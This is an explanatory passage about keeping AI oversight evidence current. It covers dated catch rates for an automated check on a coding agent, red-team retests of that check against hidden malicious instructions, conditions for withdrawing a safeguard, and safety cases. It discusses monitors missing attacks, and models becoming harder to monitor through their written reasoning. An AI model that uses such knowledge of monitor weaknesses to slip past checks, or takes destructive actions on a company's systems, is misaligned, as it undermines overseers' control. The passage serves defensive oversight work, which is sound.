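In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. The agent may have improved, users may have become less careful, or Anthropic may have changed how it measured approvals. A catalog entry that gave the March figure without a date would have misled readers by August.

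An update can improve an automated check overall and still make it miss attacks it used to catch. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples and retested it after Anthropic had strengthened it. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the updated version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate was 12% for the old version and 7% for the new one.

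Comparisons between companies become outdated even faster. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, auto mode resisted hidden malicious instructions better than OpenAI's equivalent. The testers used versions from 17 July. By the time Anthropic published the results on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version, which Anthropic noted could change the outcome.

An oversight entry should therefore give the date of each measurement and the versions of both the agent and the check. It should also state in advance what would make its authors withdraw it. For B, the conditions might be:

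- The company replaces the agent's model or the check, and nobody has repeated the test.
- The agent gets access to systems where it can do much greater or less reversible harm.
- The catch rate on newly written dangerous actions falls below a stated minimum.
- Six months pass without a new test.

Stating these conditions early matters because a company that relies on B will be reluctant to conclude that its evidence no longer holds. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor and four colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, similarly recommends that AI developers state which properties of a model their oversight depends on and forecast whether those properties will last, so that safety arguments don't "silently expire". For example, a safeguard that reads a model's written reasoning depends on the model continuing to reason in readable text.

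Several entries may also depend on the same property. Taylor recommends research into which monitoring methods are likely to get worse together for the same reasons. If a catalog recorded these dependencies, its editors could review all the affected entries together. Otherwise a team might replace one outdated safeguard with another that has the same problem.

Software companies update their products too often for a full trial of every version to be practical. Each version could instead get a quick test of a hundred planted commands, which would reveal a fall in the catch rate from 89% to 75% but would not reliably reveal a fall to 85%. A poor result could trigger a larger trial. A withdrawn entry should stay in the catalog with the reason and date, because its list of known failures can still help people design a replacement.

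### What a safety case answers instead

Developers of aircraft and nuclear plants often have to provide a *safety case*, a structured argument that one system is safe enough for one use in one setting. AI companies have begun to write them too. The author starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

For the team with the coding agent, the main claim might be that the agent won't cause a permanent loss of customer records. The supporting claims could be that the automated check catches most destructive commands on this company's systems, that the agent has no password for the backups, and that staff can restore the records from those backups within an hour. The evidence would include a test with planted commands, a list of the agent's permissions and a recent restoration exercise.

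A safety case addresses the questions that catalog entries for single patterns leave open. Its author has to show how the safeguards work together, for instance that no single mistake can disable both the check and the backups. The author also has to describe the actual setting, which makes them less likely to use a catch rate measured in a different one.

But a safety case is a poor way to discover the options. A team that has thought only of A and B can write a careful argument for B without considering a sandbox. Two safety cases are also hard to compare, because each author chooses the claims and tests that suit one system. The author usually wants the system approved, too, and so has a reason to leave out awkward failures. A catalog can help with all three problems by listing alternatives, suggesting a common test and describing how similar arrangements have failed elsewhere. A reviewer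 could take the known failures in B's entry and ask the team to show why each one won't happen here.

Safety cases go out of date too. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability as "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases, but also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers make them more intelligent. A safety case that relies on such monitoring needs a date and conditions for withdrawing it as much as a catalog entry does.
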